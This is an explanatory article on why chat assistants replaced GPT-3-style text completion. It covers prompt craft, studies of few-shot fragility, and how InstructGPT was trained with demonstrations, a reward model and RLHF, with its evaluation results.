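# Why chat interfaces replaced text completion as the way to use language models

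## How GPT-3 was used: writing text for the model to continue

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is to follow a given text. It writes by repeatedly picking one of these and adding it to the text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced a language model named GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving outside developers access to it in June. Developers typed the beginning of a text, called the prompt, and the model continued it in the style the prompt implied, such as that of a shopping list or an argument between two friends. This way of using a model is called text completion.

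By 2023 hardly anyone used language models like that. People typed messages into a chat window, and the same polite assistant replied whatever the subject. The models still worked by predicting text, so the chat window wasn't technically necessary. People switched partly because of how the older method worked and how often it failed.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, units that may be a whole word or a fragment of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it:

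P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The equation is the chain rule of probability. It reduces modelling language to estimating the next token from the earlier ones, a small task that a computer can repeat billions of times. Any document can serve as training material, because it contains the correct next token at every step. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on hundreds of gigabytes of human writing. At each step, a training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters (its internal numbers, 175 billion in the largest version) to give slightly more probability to the token that actually came next. A model trained this way, with no further training to be helpful, is called a base model.

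To write with a base model, a program runs the model to get the probabilities of the next token, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a different text each time. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less predictable.

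Nothing marks the end of an answer when a base model generates text. The model can predict the end of a document, but the document may continue long after the part the user wanted. Users therefore set a length limit or a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the program stop generating text. The stop sequence was often a line break.

### Why a base model has no speaker

The training text came from an enormous number of people, and the model was trained to predict what each of them would write next. A model that has to continue a physics lecture as a physicist would, and then a quarrel on a gaming forum, can't use the same outlook and manner for both.

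In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) pointed out that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might have continued the text, rather than how one particular person would respond to it. They described the model as resembling "a superposition of authors". When the prompt leaves the situation open, successive samples can contradict one another, as if different people had written them.

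The prompt has to establish who is writing, and everything in it counts as evidence, including its flaws. If it is full of spelling mistakes, it looks like the work of a careless writer, and the most likely continuation is more careless writing. A question is only weak evidence of who is writing, because people write questions in many kinds of document, quite a few of which don't go on to answer them.

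### The 2020 interface and the Playground

OpenAI (2020) announced its programming interface, or API, on 11 June 2020 and described it as a "text in, text out" system. A developer's program sent raw text to an address on OpenAI's servers, called a completion endpoint, and received a continuation. OpenAI contrasted the API with most AI systems, which were designed for one use, and said the API would return a completion "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". Developers could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of what they wanted.

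At first, OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 to a private beta and reviewed every proposed application before it went live. It warned that open-ended applications, which let anyone generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts, were especially open to misuse. Demand was still high. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft a few months later, it said it had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

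People who did not want to write code could use the Playground, a web page with a large text box. They typed into the box and pressed a button, and the model's continuation appeared in the same box directly after their text, distinguished only by a highlight. They could then edit both the prompt and the continuation and press the button again.

Users could adjust the model's output with controls around the text box. Gwern Branwen (2020) explained how to set them in *GPT 3*, a long essay that began as a record of experiments in the first weeks of the beta. He set the temperature as high as 1 for fiction and advised a low temperature for questions with a right answer. A second control, nucleus sampling, limits the model to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and he left that at about 0.95. A "best of" setting had the model write several completions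 independently and returned the one with the highest overall probability. Branwen found this useful for tricky questions but risky for poetry, where it tended to produce loops and memorised poems. The Playground could also show the probability of each token, which he used to find where a completion had gone wrong. To get dependable results, a newcomer had to understand these controls and also get the prompt right.

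### One question, three prompts

OpenAI's researchers later published a list of schematic examples of what customers had sent to GPT-3. It stands in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training to carry out requests. Many of the GPT-3 prompts on the list are not requests at all. They are documents with the end missing:

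```
Baby name ideas for a boy:
1. Alfred
2. Theo
3.
```

Another prompt is an unfinished story that stops just after someone startles a character named Casey. A third contains an instruction to rephrase a sentence, followed as a precaution by the label "Alternate phrasing:" and an opening quotation mark, so that the only natural continuation is the rephrased sentence.

One of the question-and-answer prompts on the list ends by asking for the capital of California. We can use this task to compare the main styles of prompt.

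The simplest prompt is a question alone, and the list includes some of these, such as "Who was the best human who ever lived?" A base model may well answer the question. It may also add a second question, since a line like "What is the capital of California?" appears on quiz sheets and in homework, where the next question is about the capital of Oregon. Or it may treat the line as the start of a forum post and explain why somebody wants to know. Branwen wrote that if the model responds to a question about how many eyes a horse has by starting a knock-knock joke, the prompt needs rethinking. Each of these continuations is a reasonable guess, not a malfunction, because the model has only one line of the document.

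The customer's actual prompt avoided the problem because it was a few-shot prompt, one that shows several worked examples of a task and leaves the last one unfinished. It opens with "Q:" and the question of who Batman is, followed on the next line by "A:" and a one-sentence answer. Two nonsense questions follow, about "torsalplexity" and "Devz9", each answered with only a question mark. Then come a question about George Lucas with its answer, the question about California, and a final "A:" with nothing after it. The document is now a list of questions with short factual answers, or a question mark where there is no answer to give, so the name of a city is by far the most likely continuation. A user would still want a stop sequence, such as the next "Q:", because without one the model tends to continue the list with questions of its own after giving the answer.

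The remaining style is the transcript. One of the chat prompts on the list begins with a description of "a conversation with an AI assistant" who is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Below this, the customer has written a short exchange with one party's lines labeled "Human" and the other's "AI". The human says hello and asks who is there, and the AI replies that OpenAI created it and offers help. The human then mentions feeling low, and the prompt ends with "AI:". If the question about California replaced that last remark, the most likely continuation would be a friendly sentence that names Sacramento.

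This looks like a chat with an assistant to someone who met language models later, but in 2020 it was a document about an assistant. The user had invented the assistant, described it and written its first lines, and the model predicted what such a character would say next. It would also have predicted the human's next line if a stop sequence had not cut it off. The next entry in the appendix sets up a man called Steven, who likes Netflix, has not left home for two weeks, and answers an invitation to the cinema with a mumbled refusal. The model was no more tied to the assistant than to Steven, and could write lines for either character with the same parameters.

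Customers seldom gave the ordinary GPT-3 plain commands, because they had adapted their prompts to a model that continued text. OpenAI's researchers therefore had to pay contractors to write the instructions they needed to train the first InstructGPT models.

### Prompting as a craft

The people who got the most out of GPT-3 were those who became good at imagining documents. Branwen asked himself how the text he wanted would begin if a person had already written it. To get a simple summary, he wrote that his second-grader had asked him what a passage meant, and let the model supply the explanation. OpenAI's list of customer prompts contains almost the same wording, so the trick had spread. To get an essay in his own style, he typed a line announcing a new essay by Gwern Branwen, and the model produced what he considered an uncanny imitation. Other writers' names worked too.

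When the model kept wandering off, he wrote the first words of the answer himself. He had to do this for his literary parodies, because GPT-3 would begin one and then slide into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Once he had written the first two or three sentences of a parody, the model finished it and went on to produce dozens more. He estimated that he kept about one in five of GPT-3's poems, and at times one in three, while with GPT-2 he had to read 50 to 100 to find one worth keeping. These figures are one enthusiast's impression of his own selections, without blind ratings, but they help explain why people put up with the trouble.

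Reynolds and McDonell, who called the craft prompt programming, tried to explain what made prompts work. They started with a prompt that seems clear to a person, consisting of an instruction to translate French to English, a colon, and a French sentence. Most often when this failed, GPT-3 continued in French, because nothing in the prompt ruled out a French passage two sentences long. It helped to add a line break after the sentence, put quotation marks around it, or refer to "this French sentence" in the instruction, but more French was still possible. The reliable solution was a layout in which any sensible continuation had to be the translation. They argued that a good prompt must fit the wanted continuation and also make unwanted ones implausible.

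Reynolds and McDonell tested two such layouts on a standard collection of French sentences with English reference translations. One, the "simple colon" prompt, put "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" on the next line. The other described a masterful translator who renders the phrase flawlessly. As a baseline, they re-ran the prompts from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper. The scores are BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match the reference. Babbage and Curie were two of the smaller models on OpenAI's API, and Reynolds and McDonell inferred that they had 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

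| Prompt | Examples shown | Babbage | Curie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's original format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's original format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's original format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage it scored slightly lower, and only the masterful translator prompt did better than OpenAI's format. Adding one example made the colon prompt worse on both models. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that GPT-3 was treating the lone example as the beginning of a story, so that its content leaked into the next translation. They took these results as evidence that examples mostly show which task to do and teach the model little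 that it hasn't already learned from its training text. That is very plausible for translation, since ten sentences are too few to teach French vocabulary. But translation is a single task, and their wider claim that OpenAI's paper had underrated GPT-3 across many tasks rests on trials they mention without reporting scores.

Prompt writers could also use characters to shape the response. To get a certain kind of answer to a moral question, Reynolds and McDonell suggested putting it to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose names evoke assumptions that would take paragraphs to spell out. For a patient explanation, they recommended a scene between a teacher and a student, which could imply the tone fairly easily. If the prompt instead ordered the model to be thorough, keep things simple and point out mistakes, the model might continue it as a comic dialogue in which one party grows more and more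 exasperated with the other.

They also used prompts to make the model work in stages, for instance by adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" after a problem. They reasoned that a model that has to answer in the very next token can't write out intermediate results. The idea later became influential, but their own example shows how unreliable GPT-3 was. The problem was to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. GPT-3 wrote out its steps and correctly found that f(3) is 9, but gave the final answer as 27 instead of 81.

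In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) had the model begin a story from four slightly different prompts, five times each, and reported that small changes of wording could produce radically different quality. He argued that if GPT-3 fails at a task, that shows only that the prompt did not work. Branwen agreed and scolded critics who tried one prompt and declared the task impossible. This reasoning is sound, and the translation scores support it. But it was little help to a business that wanted to sort customer emails, because the only way to tell whether the prompt was bad or the task was beyond the model was to try more prompts.

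### How fragile few-shot prompts were

Worked examples were the standard remedy for an ambiguous prompt, and in 2021 two research groups measured how dependable the remedy was.

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) separately varied the format of a few-shot prompt, the examples in it and the order of those examples. Much of their analysis used SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a system has to label positive or negative, so guessing scores about 50%. They drew ten sets of four examples, arranged each set in all 24 possible orders and ran the resulting prompts on a GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Changing only the order could take accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a case with just two examples, the model scored 88.5% when an unkind remark about Disney sequels came before praise for a small independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

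Those numbers come from a small GPT-3 model. The 175-billion-parameter model was far steadier on film reviews. With four examples, its accuracy averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across five random sets of examples. Its accuracy varied much more on other tasks. It averaged 61.0% when sorting news stories into four topics, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, and 45.2% when judging whether one statement follows from another, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Adding examples could also lower accuracy. When the large model sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, its accuracy fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight.

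Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases in the model's predictions. The model is more likely to predict labels that are frequent in the prompt and labels that appear near its end. The second bias can override the first. After three positive reviews and one final negative, the small model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The model is also more likely to predict words that were common in its training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". All three biases are to be expected in a program that continues text, because writers repeat themselves and use some words more than others, and they are a problem only because the user wanted a classifier.

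The diagnosis led to a simple correction called contextual calibration. (This differs from statistical calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.) The user replaces the new review in the prompt with a meaningless entry such as "N/A" and notes the probability of each label. For one prompt, the small model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, where an unbiased classifier would have given 50%. The user then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the meaningless entry and chooses the label with the larger result. A review rated 60% positive and 40% negative would be labeled positive without the correction. After the division, it scores 0.97 for positive and 1.05 for negative, so the label becomes negative. On the news topics, the correction raised the large model's four-example average from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the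 deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. Gains on other tasks were smaller, and accuracy fell slightly in some cases.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied how the order of examples in a prompt affects accuracy, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on eleven classification tasks. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on Subj, where the system separates subjective sentences from objective ones. The 2.7-billion-parameter model varied less on Subj, by 2.9 points, because it was guessing, with an average of 49.1% on a two-way choice. The figures for the largest model rest on fewer runs than the others, since the cost of the API limited Lu and colleagues to two sets of examples in twelve orders each.

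"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" found that a good order of examples for one model often did not work on another, which was discouraging for anyone who collected good prompts. The researchers ranked all 24 orders of one set of examples by accuracy on each model and compared the rankings. The correlation between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was 0.05, so a good order on one gave almost no information about the other. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Contextual calibration raised accuracy considerably on the largest GPT-2, but large differences between orders remained. The researchers also developed their own method, in which the model generated unlabelled test sentences. They ran every order on those sentences and favoured the orders whose predictions were not concentrated on one label. This produced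 an average relative improvement of 13%, but casual users of the Playground were not going to carry out a procedure designed for researchers.

These findings concern models from 2019 and 2020 and should not be read as describing current ones, but the order of examples still affects newer models. In *Order Matters* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested fourteen open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For each task they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders. Changing the order shifted accuracy by a standard deviation of between 1.2 and 3.6 points, depending on the model, with GPT-5 Nano at 2.3. On average, the order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples (2.0 points against 2.3). These shifts are well below the 10.7 points that Lu and colleagues recorded for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews, although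 the comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the later prompts held at least eight examples. Li and colleagues did not have the budget to test full-size commercial models, so how much order matters for those remains open. They also found that an order that worked well on one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random one on another.

### What changed afterwards

The chat assistants of 2023 differed from the Playground of 2020 in three ways. These changes arrived close together, and people often speak of them as one invention.

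Instruction training is further training that makes a model carry out a request instead of continuing it as text. After it, the model reliably answers "Name some rare gems" with a list of gems, and the user doesn't have to start the list to set the pattern. The assistant character is the single helpful speaker that developers train a model to be by default, so users no longer have to set one up at the start of the prompt. The chat window is an interface that gives the user a box for messages, shows the replies separately and keeps the conversation going from one message to the next.

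The assistant character, instruction training and the chat window can each exist without the others. The customer who wrote a friendly AI into a prompt in 2020 had an assistant character on a base model in a plain text box. InstructGPT followed instructions, but its users still typed raw text into the same kind of box. A programmer could have built a chat window for talking to Steven on the original GPT-3 by adding the labels out of the user's sight and stopping the model at the end of each of his lines. Each change therefore needs its own explanation, and the fragile prompts of 2020 are most relevant to instruction training.

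## How InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions

OpenAI's researchers thought GPT-3 handled requests badly because it had been trained to predict the next token on a web page, while users wanted it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the prediction objective "misaligned". Making a model larger improves its predictions, but doesn't necessarily make it better at doing what the user asked.

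OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, made the same diagnosis for a general audience. In its example, GPT-3 was given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered the request, starting with how people went to the moon and took pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the project, explained that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. A page with one such request could easily be a list of them.

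OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions, in three steps. It first paid people to write good answers to sample prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. It then had people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, it trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly. Training on human judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers had developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text, before OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT.

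### Where the instructions came from

Since users of plain GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions, contractors had to write the first prompts. Some were tasks the contractors thought up themselves. Others paired an instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, with several example queries and answers. The contractors based the rest on vague descriptions of the uses companies had proposed when applying for API access.

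OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in beta in January 2021. Customers now had a model that accepted plain instructions, and the prompts they typed into the Playground became the main source of data for the later steps. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, a message warned them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. The researchers removed personal information and near-duplicates, and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the number of training prompts for each step:

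| Step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The demonstration prompts were less varied than you would expect from their number. When a contractor wrote an instruction with five examples, for instance, the researchers turned it into five training prompts, each showing four examples and leaving a different one for the model to answer.

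Contractors also sorted the customers' prompts by purpose. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 45.6% of the prompts asked the model to generate new text, such as stories or advertisements. Questions without a supplied source text made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summaries 4.2%. Only 3.5% asked for classification, the task on which Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues had measured GPT-3's instability.

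The sample prompts labeled "chat" in the InstructGPT paper's appendix are unfinished transcripts like those that customers had written for GPT-3, not messages from a chat window. In one, a friendly AI assistant is talking to someone who wants to cancel a subscription. Another features an enlightened Buddha, and a third features Marv, a chatbot who answers questions reluctantly and sarcastically. To do well on these prompts, the model had to play whichever character the user had set up, so instruction training didn't give it one fixed personality.

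InstructGPT's training still included text continuation. About 15% of the ranking prompts were unfinished texts, such as the opening of a story, and the contractors had to infer what the writer wanted. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. John Schulman, one of the researchers, later criticised "helpful completion" as a task.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who did well on a screening test, which partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth Bangladeshi and 17% American. When comparing answers, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. InstructGPT was therefore trained to give the answers that this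 small group, following OpenAI's instructions, thought users wanted.

### Imitating good answers

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the next token, as GPT-3's original training did, but each document is now a prompt followed by an answer that a contractor wrote. After enough of these examples, the model predicts that the most likely text to follow a request is an answer to it. The contractors' answers were mostly short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts they wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts.

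The researchers trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. The researchers continued because people preferred the answers the model gave after longer training.

Imitation is limited because a demonstration shows the model only one good answer. Rankings of the model's own answers add information about which are nearly right and which are useless.

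### Turning rankings into a score

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking of K answers provided K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons as training data, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. They used the same small reward model for every size of InstructGPT. It saved computing power, and they had found that training could be unstable with a reward model of 175 billion parameters. The training algorithm reduces this quantity, called the loss:

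loss(θ) = −1/(K(K − 1)/2) × E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here θ stands for the reward model's parameters, x for the prompt, y₁ for the answer the contractor preferred, y₂ for the one ranked lower, and r for the score the model gives an answer. E is the average over all the comparisons in the data set, and the fraction in front keeps prompts with long rankings from counting for more than the others. The logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%.

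Suppose that a contractor ranks four answers to the moon-landing request in the order A, B, C, D. The reward model currently scores them 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and −1.0, so it has B and C the wrong way round. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the contractor's choice:

| Preferred answer, other answer | Difference in score | Probability of the contractor's choice | Loss |
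| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A, D | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B, C | −0.5 | 38% | 0.97 |
| B, D | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |
| C, D | 2.5 | 92% | 0.08 |

The average loss is 0.34, and nearly half of the total comes from B and C. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to raise B's score and lower C's. Swapping those two scores would lower the average to 0.25. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

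At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs of answers together. Each answer then appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted those examples too closely to judge new ones well. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem and needed less computing.

To test whether the scores reflected only the tastes of the contractors who had supplied the rankings, the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups' rankings at a time. The models predicted the preferences of contractors in those four groups 72.4% of the time, and of those in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The contractors disagreed with one another often enough that accuracy couldn't have been much higher. However, all five groups were hired through the same process, so the result may not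 apply to other people.

### Training against the score

In the third step, the model receives a customer's prompt and writes its own response. The reward model scores the response, and the episode ends without anyone replying to the model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The researchers ran 256,000 episodes, so the model received each prompt about eight times.

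The full quantity that training tries to increase is:

objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

φ stands for the parameters of the model in training, and π for the probabilities it assigns to text. π₀ is the model trained only on demonstrations. The first average runs over customers' prompts x and the responses y from the model in training. The second runs over passages z from GPT-3's original training text. The constants β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8 weight the second and third terms.

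The first term is the reward. The reward model only estimates what people like, so a model trained long enough on the reward alone may find answers that score well without being good. The term with β therefore penalizes drift from the demonstration model. For example, if a response has 50 tokens and training has doubled the probability of each one, the penalty is 0.02 × 50 × log 2, or about 0.69. To make up for it, the response must score 0.69 higher, which corresponds to people preferring it by two to one.

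The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers added it after they noticed that scores on standard tests had dropped, and they normally use the name InstructGPT for models trained with it.

This training took far less computing than GPT-3's original training, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9, and the reinforcement learning used 60. OpenAI argued that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new, and said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Reynolds and McDonell had made a similar argument about worked examples in a prompt. OpenAI had to bring out these abilities only once, whereas each user of GPT-3 had to do so for every task.

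The same basic loop is still in use, and outside developers can now run it. OpenAI's customer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader and updates the model based on the scores.

### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

In the main test, contractors judged the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

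That comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because it received the customer's prompt with nothing to establish what kind of document it was in. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt placed before each request. Two of them competed to write the best one, each experimenting for an hour, and the reward model's scores decided the winner. InstructGPT's share fell to 71%, plus or minus 4 points, so one general-purpose prompt closed a fair part of the gap but left most of it. This figure is more informative than the first, since an experienced user would not have sent GPT-3 a bare request.

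Contractors who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the models hadn't simply learned the preferences of the people who trained them.

The contractors also checked for specific faults. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was also better at keeping to explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs or less.

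The gains in truthfulness on general questions were smaller. The researchers measured this with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The preprint of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* claims that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its results section describes the improvement as small but significant when people judged the answers. According to its acknowledgements, two of TruthfulQA's creators pointed out that the automatic scoring exaggerated the gains. The peer-reviewed version says only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often" than GPT-3.

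InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the researchers asked for "maximally biased and offensive language", the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The model had become more likely to follow instructions, including harmful ones. OpenAI had asked the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness to the user first, and left the question of when a model should refuse for later work.

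The researchers found no significant improvement in bias. They measured it with pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she", and calculated how evenly the model divided its probability between the two, with an even split scoring 1. On Winogender, a set of pairs about occupations, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt asked for an unbiased response, GPT-3's score rose to 0.796 while InstructGPT's dropped to 0.696. The researchers suspected that instructions made the model favor one sentence more strongly, whether or not that sentence matched a stereotype.

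The training carried over to kinds of requests that were rare in the training data. More than 96% of the data was in English, but InstructGPT could write a story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered the same request with three more story ideas, also in French. When the researchers asked what a list in a short computer program was for, InstructGPT gave a slightly wrong explanation, while GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the point and kept no statistics, and they noted that GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time.

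InstructGPT also made mistakes that a careful person would not make. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it first answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers thought the second mistake came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward intellectual humility. The contractors may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned to do the same.

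### Why not train on existing data sets?

Other researchers were also training language models to follow instructions, but without paying people to rank answers. FLAN (Wei et al., 2021) and T0 (Sanh et al., 2021) are both large collections of existing research data sets, covering tasks such as question answering and classification, with plain-language instructions added. Models trained on such collections get better at research tasks they haven't seen.

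OpenAI's researchers trained one version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, then compared both with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with the competition-winning prompt, and worse than the model that had learned only from contractors' demonstrations.

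That last result suggests that the kind of request matters more than the number of examples, because the demonstration model learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. Research data sets favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. But these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also thought that these data sets lacked the variety of real requests.

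However, the prompts in this comparison came from InstructGPT's own users, and the contractors followed OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI also used its own reward model to choose which versions of FLAN and T0 to test. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method would be best for the tasks that FLAN and T0 were built from. OpenAI's researchers thought the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data.

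### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made GPT-3 worse at some things it had done well. The researchers called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability that comes from making a model do what people want. They worried that if the loss was large, developers would keep using models without this training.

The largest losses were in translation and in reading tests. SQuADv2 consists of questions about passages, some of which the passages don't answer, and DROP's questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most sensible ending for a short description. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters. The HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct choices, the reading scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the translation scores are BLEU. All run from 0 to 100.

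| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF without original text | RLHF with original text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
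| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning without any text from GPT-3's training data cut the translation score by about a third. Mixing in passages from that data, as the γ term does, recovered most of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It hardly changed the contractors' preference for InstructGPT.

The repair was incomplete, and InstructGPT still scored little more than half as much as GPT-3 on DROP without examples. Most of this drop occurred before reinforcement learning, since the demonstration model had already fallen to 15.8. That model could still do the task when the prompt included examples, scoring 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on some other tests. With examples, its accuracy at judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage was 76.5%, compared with 61.4% for GPT-3.

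The researchers also tried a simpler fix on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to hold it closer to its starting point, for which they used plain GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its normal value, the reading scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. They concluded that the model needed training on ordinary text to keep the abilities it had learned from such text.

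### Was completion worse for everyone?

The 85% figure is based mostly on prompts from people who were already using an instruction model, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to the ordinary GPT-3. Many of these were half-finished documents written to suit that model. The results did not change significantly, although the largest InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is good evidence that the preference for InstructGPT did not come only from the way people had phrased their prompts.

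The choice of judges is a harder problem, because the contractors had not written the prompts and had to guess what each writer wanted. For close decisions, OpenAI's guidelines told them to ask which output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". That standard is sensible for a request to summarise an email, but less obviously right for the opening of a horror story, whose writer may want something an assistant would never say. It also brought the idea of a helpful assistant into the evaluation, even though the model had no fixed character.

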